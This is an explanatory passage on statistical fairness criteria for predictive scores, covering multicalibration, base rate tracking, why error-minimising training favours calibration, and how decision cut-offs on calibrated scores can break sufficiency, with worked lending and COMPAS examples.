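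*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the groups with an ordinary learning program instead of going through them one at a time. The amount of data it needs grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. This is the best possible dependence on ε. The paper also proves that measuring how far an existing predictor is from multicalibration can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated one. Checking calibration within one group is simple, but an outside auditor may be unable to check a very large family of groups.

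### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, the requirement of equal average errors across groups, in 2022. Put another way, the difference between two groups' average scores must match the difference between their average outcomes:

E(R | A = a) − E(R | A = b) = E(Y | A = a) − E(Y | A = b).

According to Stewart and colleagues, the idea is that groups should be treated differently only to the extent that they differ in relevant ways, as measured by the difference in their average outcomes.

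Base rate tracking is the comparative weakening of mean-fairness, because it allows average errors as long as they are the same in every group.

Eva calls sufficiency "weak calibration" and argues that it is not enough for fairness, and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. Sufficiency can hold even when scores do not match success rates. Suppose that in both groups, 40% of people with a score of 0.2 succeed and 50% of people with a score of 0.9 do.

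| Group | People who scored 0.2 | People who scored 0.9 | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 90 | 0.83 | 49% |
| b | 90 | 10 | 0.27 | 41% |

Sufficiency holds, but the average scores differ by 0.56 and the success rates by only 0.08. Someone who took the scores literally would think the gap in success rates was seven times as large as it is. Sufficiency allows this because it does not depend on the numerical values of the scores. Full calibration within every group prevents it by making every group's average error zero. *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes a real case, in which the COMPAS risk scores satisfy weak calibration but depart from base rate tracking.

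In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva argues that base rate tracking is closely related to Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness but avoids some of that version's conceptual problems. Both criteria compare people or groups with each other, so neither can detect an error that is the same for everyone.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

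A program trained only to minimise its prediction errors will often come close to calibration within groups. Liu and colleagues explain this using the excess risk, which is the difference between the program's average error and the lowest average error achievable with the same features and the person's group.

The arithmetic is the same as for multicalibration. Suppose that the members of group a with a score of 0.6 have a success rate of 70%. Raising their scores to 0.7 would lower their mean squared error by 0.1², or 0.01. If a program's predictions leave little room for improvement, there cannot be many such errors left to correct. For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that

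calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk),

where the gap is an average over all groups. The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap. For a single group a, the bound is 2 √(excess risk / P(A = a)), so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. With an excess risk of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.2 for one that makes up 1%.

Liu and colleagues also trained programs in the ordinary way on income data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores came fairly close to satisfying calibration and sufficiency for many groupings, even when the program did not use group membership.

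The theorem gives only a weak guarantee when group membership affects the outcome and cannot be inferred from the other features. The excess risk can then be large, because the benchmark uses the person's group and the program does not. In the College Board's data, common regression lines based on SAT scores underpredicted women's grades by 0.12, although the lines were the best least-squares fit possible from the scores alone.

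More training cannot always solve this problem. Benger and Ligett prove in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data do not fully encode the group. They count this as an argument against "fairness through unawareness", the policy of hiding the protected attribute from the program. It is also their caveat for multicalibration, where researchers usually assume that the data determine group membership.

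Ordinary training also tends to violate other fairness criteria. Liu and colleagues prove that when groups have different success rates, a program with a small excess risk must violate demographic parity, and generally separation too, unless the outcome is almost perfectly predictable in the case of separation. They conclude that people should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in that application. This warning is reasonable, because a criterion that programs tend to meet without special effort does little to constrain them. But it applies less to checking calibration within small groups, where the theorem guarantees the least.

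### From calibrated scores to decisions

A score can satisfy sufficiency while the decisions based on it do not. Benger and Ligett (2026) study this problem. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups by their chance of repaying a loan. The scores are calibrated within each group, and the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6.

| Group | Applicants who scored 0.3 | Applicants who scored 0.7 | Applicants who scored 0.9 | Repayment rate if approved | Repayment rate if rejected |
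|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 20 | 60 | 85% | 30% |
| b | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 30% |

The last column is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. Sufficiency holds for the scores, because applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group. It fails for the decisions, because approved applicants from group a are more likely to repay than those from group b. The approved applicants include both people who scored 0.7 and people who scored 0.9, in proportions that differ between the groups.

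Renaming scores to make a sufficient score calibrated merges only scores with the same success rate, but applying a cut-off can merge scores with different success rates. Demographic parity and separation still hold after a cut-off is applied. If the distribution of scores is the same in every group, so is the share of scores above any cut-off, and for separation the same reasoning applies among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency can fail, because it compares people who have the same score, and merging scores changes who is compared.

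Mean-fairness can fail in the same way. In group a, the average score is 0.74 and 74 of the 100 applicants would repay. But if we read each approval as a prediction of 1 and each rejection as 0, the average prediction is 0.80. In group b, the average score and repayment rate are both 0.66, but the average prediction is again 0.80. The decisions overestimate repayment in both groups, although the scores are correct on average.

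Hutchinson and Mitchell's distinction between a test and its use matters here because calibration, like Cleary's criterion, concerns predictions, while Jones's criterion of fairness at position n concerns who ends up above a cut-off. Cole's example showed that equally accurate predictions can leave a group with far fewer places than its share of the best performers would suggest.

If the scores are not calibrated, a cut-off can turn their errors into unequal access. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) gives the example of a system that selected patients for extra care. Researchers found in 2019 that its calibration errors differed by race, so a cut-off could give racial groups different rates of access to care.

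Benger and Ligett's method finds the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency, given scores that are calibrated within each group. It may apply different rules to different groups and decide some cases at random. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* reports only a small loss of accuracy in experiments with credit scores, COMPAS scores and income predictions.

Satisfying sufficiency can still lead to strange decisions about individuals. A group's overall repayment rate is a weighted average of the rates among its approved and rejected applicants. For approved applicants to repay more often than rejected ones, and at the same rate in both groups, that rate must be above 74%, the higher of the two groups' overall rates. The lender could keep its rule for group b and also approve 18 of the 20 members of group a who scored 0.3, chosen at random. In both groups, about 75% of approved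 applicants and 30% of rejected ones would then repay. But the lender would approve 18 people from group a with a score at which it rejects everyone in group b.
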